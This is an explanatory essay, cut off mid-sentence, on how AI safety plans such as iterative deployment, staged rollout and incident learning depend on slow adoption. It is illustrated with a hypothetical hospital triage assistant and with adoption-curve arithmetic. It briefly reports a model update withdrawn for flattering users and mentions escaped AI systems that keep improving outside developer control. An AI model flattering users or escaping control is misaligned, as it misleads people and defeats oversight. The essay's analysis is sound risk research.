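# AI safety plans that assume slow adoption, and what happens to them if adoption is fast

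## What slow adoption means, and which plans rest on it

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals that neither their makers nor their users wanted. Some of this work happens before anyone outside the developer uses a system. Much of the rest happens after the company releases it, when the company finds and fixes problems while regulators and professional bodies work out rules. This later work takes months or years, and it does the most good if people don't yet rely on the system.

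Earlier technologies usually left time to respond, because factories and offices took years to change how they worked. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's large economic and social effects will likewise take decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe the opposing view as well, that competition would push organisations to adopt AI quickly and that a capable enough system could help install itself. People on both sides use "adoption" for several different events, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

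### One hospital group, from capability to dependence

A hypothetical hospital group has eight emergency departments that together see 1,200 patients a day. When a patient arrives, a triage nurse asks some questions, takes a few measurements and decides how long the patient can safely wait. An AI company is training a model to make this decision from the nurse's notes.

In March the company's staff try the model on old records and find that it ranks patients about as well as an experienced nurse. The capability now exists, but nobody at the hospitals knows about it and nothing there has changed. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a separate stage because the first system with a given ability will probably appear inside the company that built it. They add that laboratory tests may not establish what such a system can do in the world. Hospitals have already had this problem with a tool from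 Epic, a supplier of medical-records software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly relying on doctors having already spotted the sepsis.

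In June the company opens the triage model to customers. This is the model's *release*, the moment a developer lets people outside the company use a model. The only change at the hospitals is that a doctor with a credit card can now open an account, and patients get the same care as in May.

*Adoption* is a decision by a person or organisation to use a technology. In September the group's medical director signs a contract and picks one department for a trial. The hospital now has a budget line and a handful of trained nurses, and it would lose little by cancelling. (Some nurses may have adopted the model back in July, pasting their notes into it on their phones. An employer does not always know what its staff have adopted.)

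*Integration* means building AI into working processes, with access to data and permission to act. In January the hospital's software team connects the assistant to patient records and lets it move people up or down the waiting list and order blood tests. During the trial a nurse could ignore a wrong suggestion, but now the assistant's mistake directly changes a patient's place in the queue.

*Dependence* on a system means that withdrawing it would cause serious harm or cost. Two years on, the group has stopped replacing the triage nurses who leave, and its newer recruits have never ranked a full waiting room without the assistant. One way to test for dependence is to ask what would happen if the supplier switched the assistant off on a Monday morning in winter. During the trial the nurses would have managed without it, but now ambulances would queue outside. The hospital never formally decided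 to depend on the assistant, and would struggle to say when it began to.

*Diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a population over time, such as all the hospitals in a country, and it brings risks that are hard to see from inside any one of them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes two. In a cascading failure, systems that depend on each other fail in sequence. In a monoculture, one or a few models dominate, so a subtle flaw turns up everywhere. Suppose the hospital group's assistant slightly underrates chest pain in older women. If only one hospital uses it, its figures will differ from its neighbours' and somebody may ask why, but comparing hospitals won't reveal the flaw if they all use it.

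The *adoption lag* is the time between a capability becoming available and its use by a stated share of those who could use it. The share has to be stated because the answer turns on it: if a tenth of hospital groups use the assistant after one year and half of them after four, the lag is one year or four. Economists use the phrase a little differently. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 major technologies in 139 countries, separates the time a technology takes to arrive in a country from the intensity with which the country then uses it. (A similar exercise with 31 technologies, *How do new technologies diffuse*, puts the average arrival lag at 41 years, though with wide variation and a downward trend.)

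### Three things "fast" can mean

The gap between arrival and intensity also shows up inside the hospital. Nine in ten nurses might try the assistant in its first week, which is the kind of fast adoption that makes headlines. Consulting it for most of their patients within a few months would be a different kind of adoption. A third kind would be the hospital letting the assistant set the queue, with nobody reading its reasons before a patient moves.

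*Fast integration* means that people quickly come to use AI heavily or let it act unchecked. Having many people try it is not enough, because trying AI can be very different from using it heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, while the technology accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Hours are a reasonable measure of heavy use but a poor measure of unchecked action, because a nurse who reads every suggestion spends longer with the assistant than a colleague who has stopped reading. The hospital's rules may also stay the same when nurses stop checking. A nurse who has to press "approve" might overrule the assistant several times a shift in the first month, and by the sixth press the button while talking to the next patient. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this wherever a person must approve every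 decision, because the requirement removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving without checking, or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, automatic cut-outs and monitoring that calls in a human when something looks wrong. Those may well be better, but they have to be installed before the nurses stop reading the suggestions.

### Capability and adoption keep separate clocks

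How quickly models improve is separate from how quickly people adopt them. Suppose the AI company releases three models in eighteen months, each much better than the last, while the hospital group's lawyers are still negotiating over patient data for the first one. Capability is growing fast, but adoption has barely begun. Adoption can also be very fast after models stop improving. A staff shortage and a price cut might persuade the group to connect the existing assistant in all eight departments before winter ends, even though it still has the faults it had last year.

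Sarma and colleagues describe both combinations for the economy as a whole. Rapid progress with slow adoption worries some researchers because outsiders would see little of what the newest systems can do. Gradual progress with rapid adoption could still transform an economy. Separating the speed of progress from the speed of adoption also resolves some disagreements. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

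Slow adoption gives regulators and safety researchers time, but a month of delay doesn't always add a month of safety. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense", which means much of the change AI could already bring hasn't happened yet. When the hospital's lawyers finally finish, the group will probably install the third model rather than the first, without having spent eighteen months learning how the first one goes wrong.

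### Six plans

Six kinds of plan for making AI safe depend on what happens between capability and dependence.

- Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger models and using what each one teaches to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents it as a way to understand misuse and to give society time to adapt.
- Learning from incidents means collecting reports of harm and near misses, working out the causes and changing the system before the same thing happens elsewhere. At the hospital, a nurse reports a patient who waited too long and the supplier corrects the model before the next department gets it.
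- A staged rollout opens one system to users in steps, with a chance to stop between steps. The early places may go to people who can use the system defensively, for example to find and close security holes before attackers have it.
- Regulation that catches up means that lawmakers and agencies watch how people use a technology and write rules once they understand the harms. Until then, existing law on medical devices, negligence and the like has to do the work.
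- Reliance on cautious users and a resilient society means trusting organisations to hold back important tasks until a system has proved itself on lesser ones, and building up the capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, likens that capacity to the fire brigades, building codes and wiring standards that made fire and electricity tolerable.
- Checks tied to public release put tests and outside inspections between a finished model and its first customers. A developer that finds a dangerous ability at that point can delay the release or add safeguards.

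These plans all assume that people can notice problems and fix them before they come to depend on the AI. If a nurse discovers during the trial that the assistant mishandles chest pain, she tells the supplier, ignores the assistant for those patients and carries on. If she discovers it two years later, the group must choose between keeping a triage system it knows is faulty and running emergency departments it cannot staff.

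Some advocates of these plans come close to stating the premise themselves, which is more telling than the same point from a critic. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) favours a gradual transition because it lets people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely heavily on sector-by-sector regulation, grant that it would be harder if adoption were so rapid that regulators could not step in until too late, though they had seen no such adoption in consequential tasks when they wrote. OpenAI doubts that typical regulation could do much if superintelligence spread at unprecedented speed.

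The premise can fail without disaster following. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses a neighbouring condition in symbols. Let $\tau_{\rm AI}$ be the typical interval between consequential changes in capability reaching deployment, and $\tau_{\rm response}$ the time it takes to assess those changes and respond adequately. There is a possible mismatch when

$$\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response}.$$

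The word "possible" matters because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold a change back until controls are ready. The size of each change counts as well as its timing. The hospital could create similar slack by keeping its nurses in practice and being able to go back to pen and paper within ten minutes. It could then integrate the assistant very quickly without depending on it. Few organisations pay for that sort of spare capacity once a tool seems to work, but they could choose to.

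### How a plan can hide its premise

A plan can depend on slow adoption without stating it as an assumption. Planners at RAND dealt with the general problem of unstated assumptions while helping the US Army to think decades ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans, and call it important if its negation would force significant changes in them. They warn that even organisations that write their assumptions down leave others unstated. Dewar's 2002 book on the method, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, looks for assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan would fail without them, and "vulnerable", meaning events could make them false. In one example, someone planning a romantic dinner at a seafood restaurant worries about the table and the weather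 but never asks whether the guest eats fish. In another, a manufacturer's plans in late 2000 appeared to take an endlessly growing economy for granted. The head of planning was surprised to hear this called an assumption, and the market turned before the company had properly considered a downturn.

Now suppose the hospital group writes a safety plan for its triage assistant. Staff will report every doubtful ranking, a committee will review the reports once a month, and the supplier will correct confirmed faults within ninety days. The plan never mentions adoption, and it is quite a good plan for one department in which nurses still check each ranking. To apply the RAND test, we suppose instead that all eight departments connect the assistant within three weeks and the nurses soon stop checking. The committee would then want daily figures, the authority to switch the assistant off, and a rota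 that keeps some nurses in practice. Because assuming fast adoption changes the plan that much, the original plan depends on slow adoption.

The committee may have had good reasons for meeting monthly. Perhaps it was set up for new drugs and scanners, which reached the wards one at a time. Dewar notes that once-explicit assumptions can become part of standard procedure in this way, until nobody thinks to question them. Part of his remedy is to choose "signposts", events that would show an assumption is failing. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect supply one for their own position when they name the adoption rate of new AI applications as a key metric to track.

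Checks tied to public release also depend on slow adoption, though this is hardest to see in their case because they seem to come before adoption. Release is only when outsiders get a model. If the AI company's engineers have already built it into their daily work, with access to the company's code and permission to change it, then integration began before the check.

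## How much use builds up before a problem can be fixed

The hospital group's monthly committee and ninety-day repairs were adequate for one department but would not have been for eight. How badly such a plan fails depends on how long people take to act and how much the system is used in the meantime. *Detection time* runs from the first harmful use until someone able to act recognises the problem. *Response time* runs from then until a fix or rule takes effect where people use the system. *Exposure* is the amount of use, or the share of users, that the fault affects before anyone corrects it.

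It is easy to stop counting exposure too early. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other machines, counts several kinds of government action as a substantive response, including the start of a formal regulatory review. That is a fair test of whether officials have begun to act, but a patient with chest pain remains exposed to the problem until the waiting list changes.

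### The share using a system when the fix arrives

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then quick, then slow again as the last holdouts come round. The simplest such curve is the logistic. Let $F$ be the share of eventual users who have already adopted. The logistic curve assumes that new adoption is proportional both to $F$, because people copy existing users, and to $1-F$, because only those people are left to persuade:

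$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \lambda F(1-F).$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the speed. Under this equation the odds, $F/(1-F)$, grow exponentially at rate $\lambda$. *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) derives from it the time adoption takes to climb from any share $p_1$ to a higher share $p_2$:

$$\Delta t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left[\frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p_2)}\right].$$

As adoption rises from 10% to 90%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. If this takes $T$ years, then $\lambda = \ln 81/T \approx 4.39/T$.

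Now suppose someone recognises a fault when adoption stands at 10%, and the fix takes effect $R$ years later. The odds start at 1/9 and grow by a factor of $e^{4.39R/T}$ in the meantime. Converting the odds back into a share gives the fraction using the system when the fix arrives:

$$S = \frac{1}{1+9e^{-4.39R/T}}.$$

Only the ratio of $R$ to $T$ matters. The table uses a response time of three years. Its last column covers the case where the fault is already doing damage at 10% but nobody can see the damage for another two years, so five years pass in total.

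| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Share using it at the fix, harm visible at once | Share using it at the fix, harm visible after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 25% |
| 8 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 61% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 99% |

A regulator might take three years to fix a problem with AI triage in hospitals. If adoption is slow, most hospitals will still be doing triage without AI by then, but with the fastest adoption, nearly all will have switched to it and some will have stopped replacing nurses who leave.

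Comparing final shares somewhat exaggerates the difference in total exposure, because even in the fast case there are few users in the early months. The area under the curve during the response is $(T/4.39)\ln[0.9/(1-S)]$. For a country with 1,000 hospitals, all of which eventually adopt, this gives about 410 hospital-years of faulty triage when $T$ is 20 and 1,500 when $T$ is 3. Exposure therefore rises less than fourfold, while the final share rises fivefold.

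A $T$ of 3 would be much faster than the average in either of two studies of earlier technologies. *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) estimates that the internet took an average of 16.1 years to go from 1% to 99% of its eventual level within a country, or about 7.7 years from 10% to 90% on a logistic curve. The average speed in *Investigating international new product diffusion speed*, which covers mobile phones, home computers, camcorders and CD players, works out at about eight years.

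Three years is a believable response time when the regulator already has the power to act. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) traced medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew because of side effects. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first report of the side effect was four years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal was three. A quarter of the drugs took eight years or more to go from report to withdrawal. Some of that time is arguably still detection, since one published case may not convince anybody. "First withdrawal" means withdrawal in the first country to act, and only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide.

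Three years may be optimistic where the power doesn't exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

The logistic curve is a simplification, but a fairly harmless one here. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) compared 120 mature technologies and found that their growth paths have very similar shapes, slightly lopsided compared with the logistic. Using Wagenvoort's preferred curve changes the 18%, 61% and 90% for a three-year response to 19%, 64% and 90%. It is harder to know where on the curve a technology stands. Wagenvoort estimates that solar power has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level. A regulator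 who thinks adoption is at 10% could be wrong by a lot, and will find out only afterwards. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) adds that S-curves are empirical regularities, not causal laws, and that careless use of them makes contested processes look inevitable. The curve is used here to stress-test a plan, and it would be a poor basis for predicting that AI must spread in three years.

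### Heavy use finds faults sooner

The calculation so far has a serious weakness, because it assumes that people recognize the problem at 10% adoption, whatever the speed, and that the response takes equally long in every case. But heavy use exposes many faults. A rare fault might go unnoticed for years in a product with few users, and slow adoption would then delay its discovery.

Suppose that one use in a million harms someone, that investigators need ten cases to recognise the fault, and that the fix takes 30 days. At 100,000 uses a day, the fault harms one person every ten days, so the tenth case comes after 100 days. Three more people are harmed during the repair, for a total of about 13. At 100 million uses a day, the tenth case comes in under two and a half hours. The fault then harms 100 people a day for 30 days, for a total of about 3,010.

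In symbols, with harm rate $p$, daily use $u$, a threshold of $k$ cases and a response of $R$ days, detection takes $k/(pu)$ days and the total harmed is

$$k + puR.$$

Ten people are affected before the supplier learns about the fault, whether adoption is slow or fast. Heavier use produces those ten cases sooner, but it also adds more cases during each day of the repair. To keep the total at 13 with 100 million uses a day, the supplier would have to finish the repair in about 43 minutes.

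With slow adoption, more of the use happens after the repair, when this fault no longer poses a risk. The busier system has the same risk per use, and it also helps a thousand times as many people each day. Both facts belong in any decision about how fast to adopt, a question that economists have modelled directly.

The counterpoint gets stronger when reporting is poor. If victims or doctors report only one case in ten, 100 cases must occur before investigators see ten. The quiet system then runs for 1,000 days before anyone recognises the fault, and the busy one runs for a day. The totals are 103 and 3,100 cases, so the busy system still does more damage, but about 30 times as much instead of 230.

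Covid vaccination is a real case of fast detection. US regulators authorised the Janssen vaccine on 27 February 2021. Health agencies recommended a pause 45 days later, on 13 April, after six reports of a rare clot in the veins of the brain combined with low platelets (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021, *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*). *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines* reports eight severe clotting events among 7 million US recipients, or roughly one in a million. At that rate, a trial with 40,000 volunteers would most likely have found none.

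The agencies could act that quickly because they were already looking for rare reactions and had the authority to recommend a pause. More evidence alone doesn't produce a faster response. Onakpoya and colleagues found that drugs whose side effects were reported sooner after launch did not leave the market any sooner after the first report.

### Harms that come late, or all at once

Heavy use speeds up discovery much less when harm takes time to appear. Suppose the one-in-a-million injury shows up two years after the use that caused it. The tenth case now appears on day 830 in the quiet system and on day 730 in the busy one, so a thousand times as much use brings discovery forward by only 100 days. By the end of the repair, the quiet system has harmed 86 people and the busy one 76,010, though most of the injuries in both systems have yet to show up.

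Delays like this are common with medicines. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that the median time from launch to the first report was 5.5 years for heart damage and 15 years for drug abuse. Some of that delay was presumably slow recognition of harm that had already happened, but exposure builds up either way. At the hospital, the nurses' fading ability to rank patients in the waiting room is a similarly delayed harm, because it produces no incident to report until the assistant goes down.

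Some harms also remain after the problem is fixed. The vaccine pause stopped new injections for ten days but could not undo earlier ones. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* later reported 54 cases of the clotting syndrome among people vaccinated by the end of August, 39 of whom had received the vaccine before the pause. (This count used a broader definition than the original six cases.) The problem is harder with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Clymer and colleagues worry that a stolen or escaped system could keep improving after it leaves the developer's control. Response time would then have no obvious end. If a single case would be a catastrophe, waiting for several cases before responding is too late.

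For harms like these, the developer needs to find the fault before users do, and ordinary testing does this badly. A test of 1,000 queries has about one chance in a thousand of revealing a one-in-a-million fault. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if the model's usual answer is harmless. The riskiest queries in a small sample follow a regular pattern, which the method extends to estimate the riskiest query in a much larger sample. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of those for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

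This is useful because it replaces some exposure with computation. But the developer must already know which behaviour to look for. For example, a triage supplier that had never considered chest pain in older women would not have run the test. The method also relies on test queries resembling real ones.

Both calculations also assume that harm arrives at a steady rate, but a fault shared by every copy may cause its harm all at once. Suppose the triage assistant miscounts waiting times only on the night the clocks go back. Averaged over a year, it still causes harm in one use in a million, but at 100 million uses a day, that means 36,500 injuries in one day and none on the other 364. The tenth case arrives within half a minute, but a repair that takes 30 days comes too late to prevent the rest. If hospitals used unrelated systems, their faults would probably occur on different nights, and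 the early ones could serve as warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a market that looks more like the shared case, with a small number of general models underlying a wide array of applications.

### Updates skip the adoption lag

A shared model is easier to repair because the supplier can correct every copy at once, but an update can also introduce a new fault into every copy.

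Old stock slows the spread of new physical products. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) gives the example of catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust. Within a year of their regulated introduction, every new car sold in the United States had one, but it took ten years for them to reach 80% of the cars on the road. A fault in the converters would have affected only a small part of the fleet in the first year. A model that runs on the supplier's servers has no old stock to slow its spread. If 1,000 hospitals have connected the triage assistant and the supplier replaces the model on Tuesday night, all 1,000 are using the new one on Wednesday. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 spread in this way, and the company withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

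The logistic curve doesn't apply here, because nobody is making a new decision to adopt. The share exposed starts at 100%, and a quick response can only shorten the exposure. It makes no difference whether the hospitals took three years or twenty to connect the assistant, because that time let people learn about the original model, and its replacement reaches every hospital at once.

Some customers can avoid this by staying on one version, and a supplier who has kept the old model can restore it within hours. Restoring it helps only if someone has noticed the fault and the old model doesn't share it. A model update can't deliver professional training or legislation.

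Updates may also arrive faster than the hospital group can review them. If the supplier ships one every three months and each review takes nine months, the interval between changes is shorter than the response time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses this mismatch in symbols. The paper also defines a "capability–control gap", which is roughly what deployed systems can do minus people's capacity to evaluate, constrain and interrupt them. It warns that the timing mismatch does not by itself establish that this gap is widening.

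Each of the hospital's reviews takes nine months. If its reviewers can work on three updates at once, they finish one every three months and stay three updates behind indefinitely. If they can handle only one at a time, then after three years the supplier has shipped twelve updates and the hospital has reviewed four. The response time alone therefore cannot distinguish a steady backlog from a growing one. The paper notes that a constant gap may already be too large to be safe, while a widening one may leave enough margin for some time. It offers no agreed scale for measuring either side of the gap, so anyone who claims that AI is outrunning control still has to show it for a particular system and safeguard.

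## Why earlier technologies spread slowly, and whether the reasons hold for AI

Electric motors took about 30 years to spread through American factories, which left plenty of time to deal with any faults in them. Based on the yearly figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, electric motors accounted for 12% of the horsepower of factory equipment in 1904, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929. On a logistic curve, growth at that pace takes 31 years to go from 10% to 90%. If a fault had been discovered when motors had a 10% share and had taken three years to fix, their share would have grown only to about 15% in that time. Whether AI will leave as much time depends on what slowed the adoption of motors and whether the same obstacles still exist.

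### New motors in old factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how this changed between 1880 and 1930. Owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shaft. Later they split the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor, and eventually gave every machine its own motor.

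Switching factories to electricity saved only a little energy. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that the larger gain came once machines no longer had to stand along a shaft. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others. But an owner whose steam-era plant still worked would usually have lost money by replacing it, so many just added motors to their existing equipment.

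Other things also had to change. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because utilities escaped regulation by individual towns and could build large power stations serving whole regions. The 1920s were a good time to invest in new plants. Employers also began to hire more carefully and keep workers longer, since mass immigration had ended and wages had risen by at least half. David and Wright add that a breakdown could badly disrupt an electrified plant, which made experienced, reliable workers more valuable.

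For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and nearly every branch of manufacturing sped up.

By the time factory productivity surged in the 1920s, electric motors already supplied more than half of factory horsepower. Slow economic gains are therefore weak evidence that people are slow to start using a technology. This matters for judging AI safety plans because a technology can cause harm before it brings large economic gains. A faulty motor, for example, can injure someone even in a factory too badly arranged to benefit much from electric power.

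### Adoption lags across countries

Electrification is a single case, and economists may remember it because it was so slow. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, from steamships to the internet. Records of when a country first used a technology are often missing, so they inferred the date from how use grew later. In their model, after adjusting for overall economic growth, use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently.

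For steam and motor ships, this method gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Comin and Hobijn count from the first American steamboat patent, in 1788, so the lags run from 25 years to 171. Across the 836 combinations of country and technology that gave usable estimates, the average lag was 47 years and the median 35. (The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), has an average of 45.)

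These averages would be a poor forecast for AI in a rich country. The United States and Britain adopted most of the technologies much sooner than other countries, and the lag is measured from invention, which may come long before anyone sells a usable product. But the lag ends when a country begins using a technology, and widespread use comes later still. Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones on when technologies arrive while falling further behind on how widely people use them.

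The trend is more useful than the average. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag between its invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter, both before and after 1950. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, whereas personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend can't continue forever, and they don't try to explain it. They find that differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for only 18%. So it matters a great deal whether AI is more like a railway or the internet.

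### Two cases without the usual delay

Video appointments with doctors had been possible for years before 2020, but few patients had them. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, mostly paid for them only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic to take the call. In March 2020 the government suspended those limits and let doctors use ordinary video apps. The US health department later counted about 53 million Medicare telehealth visits that year, up from under a million in 2019.

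Patients and doctors already owned the phones and computers, so a change in the payment rules could take effect almost at once. The pandemic also made the old way of working suddenly unusable, because patients could infect one another in waiting rooms. Nothing had made steam-powered factories unusable so suddenly.

Automated share trading spread without any emergency. By 2010, roughly half of American share trading was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. The exchanges were already electronic, so a firm could connect a new program without asking anyone else to reorganise their work, and it kept the profits. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in a little over half an hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the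 new curbs that followed, such as circuit breakers that halt trading, as evidence that regulators can act when a dangerous use appears, although these curbs came only after the crash was over.

In both cases, people had spent decades building the networks and devices, and the last step was a rule change or a piece of software. Neither case shows that a complicated technology can spread quickly without that groundwork. Much of what AI needs is also in place already, so the comparison with electric motors can be challenged.

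### People and organisations as the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the slower pattern. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, each of which has its own speed limit. A company can release a product online worldwide in a day, but its users still have to change their habits and learn where it goes wrong, and their employers have to rearrange jobs around it.

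Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten. The triage nurses at the hypothetical hospital may know that one ambulance crew always understates patients' pain, or that the blood lab slows down at four o'clock. A developer can't collect this knowledge from the internet. It has to work with the hospital to learn it, and privacy rules may prevent it from using what it learns there anywhere else. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect much of the learning to happen separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation.

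Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. "AI as Normal Technology" reports that most of the roughly 50 uses of statistical prediction it considered for decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal risk, still relied on simple, decades-old techniques. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe enough before a larger one could begin.

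Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, double the share that computers reached within three years of their mass-market release. But computers cost far more, and their owners may have spent many more hours on them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that better comparisons are smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years. It also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion" and still be wrong to call AI normal.

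AI resembles all of these earlier technologies in some way, so it is more informative to ask which of the old obstacles AI can get around than to look for the technology it most resembles.

### How AI might shorten its own adoption lag

Factory owners had to buy motors and eventually new buildings, but most people can use AI on a phone or computer they already own. The model usually runs on the supplier's servers, though running one at home is becoming practical. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the most capable models by a year or less. Not having to buy new equipment removes one source of delay. However, buying motors was only part of the problem in the factories, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a chatbot on every nurse's phone shows little more than that the tool is available.

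AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and take actions through software, could take on more of the hospital's work. An agent can operate the existing records system through the same screens the nurses use, so the hospital needn't wait for its supplier to build a special connection. Factories did something similar when they attached electric motors to their old drive shafts. The hospital can adopt an agent quickly because nothing else has to change, but for the same reason the gains may be modest. Using the agent would still expose patients to its mistakes from the first day.

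Liability is the strongest reason to expect hospitals to adopt AI agents slowly. If an agent orders the wrong drug, the hospital, the AI company and the records supplier could all be sued, so each has reason to refuse access until a contract settles who pays. The agent's ability to use the hospital's existing software doesn't speed up those negotiations. But liability slows only the uses that somebody asks permission for. It would do little to stop a nurse from letting an agent fill in forms through her own account, at least until something goes wrong.

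A third possibility is that AI does the integration work itself. Programmers normally spend months connecting a new system to old databases, converting records and testing the result. AI now does a good deal of programming, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. If an AI can build the connection in a week, one of the slowest steps nearly disappears. Tacit knowledge is a harder obstacle. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT Sloan, the economist Mert Demirer limits his optimism to processes that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. A model might draw out some of that knowledge by interviewing the nurses and watching them work, but the nurses would have to find time and be willing to explain what they do that isn't in the manual.

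AI is also getting cheaper quickly, whereas factories waited decades for cheap electricity. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

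Cheap AI can still be expensive to use if someone has to check its output. Suppose the assistant costs 30 cents a patient, and a nurse on $60 an hour spends two minutes checking each ranking. With 1,200 patients a day, the hospital group pays $360 for the AI and $2,400 for the checking. If the AI's price falls 13-fold each year for two years, the AI then costs about $2 a day, but the checking still costs $2,400, so the total has fallen by only 13%. After that, the group can save much more only if it stops checking. Falling prices may therefore do less to encourage hospitals to adopt the assistant than to encourage them to drop the nurse's checks.

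Rapid improvement can also give firms a reason to wait. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), the venture investor Gaurav Tewari models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait to see how good the next generation is. A key quantity is $\rho$, the share of later improvement that a system installed today can gain without new installation costs. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.3, the firm will almost certainly want AI later, and it would learn nothing extra from running a system in the meantime. A small rise in how good the firm expects future AI to be then adds more than three times as much to the value of waiting as to the value of deploying now. Tewari concludes that faster progress can mean more pilots and later commitment.

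This is a good objection to the idea that better and cheaper AI must spread faster, but it depends on $\rho$ being low. $\rho$ is high when a supplier can replace the AI model behind the triage assistant overnight, because the hospital then gets most of the improvement without reinstalling anything. The adoption model also leaves out competitors, which may make waiting impossible. A software firm that waits for a better AI model could lose its customers to one that didn't.

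Competitive pressure varies between industries, though. An ambulance goes to the nearest suitable emergency department whether or not it has the latest triage software, and a hospital that adopts such software too early may harm patients and be sued. Pressure from rivals can also produce adoption in name only, where staff use a tool because a manager is tracking usage. Programming is one field where we can see how much of this happens in practice.

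### What happened to programmers

Programmers are close to the best case for fast adoption of AI. Their work is already digital, automatic tests catch some of the mistakes, and they are better able than most workers to connect new tools themselves. If AI spreads slowly among programmers, it will probably spread slowly in hospitals too.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people would have been using AI without the researchers knowing. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but put out only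 30% more releases (finished versions that others can install).

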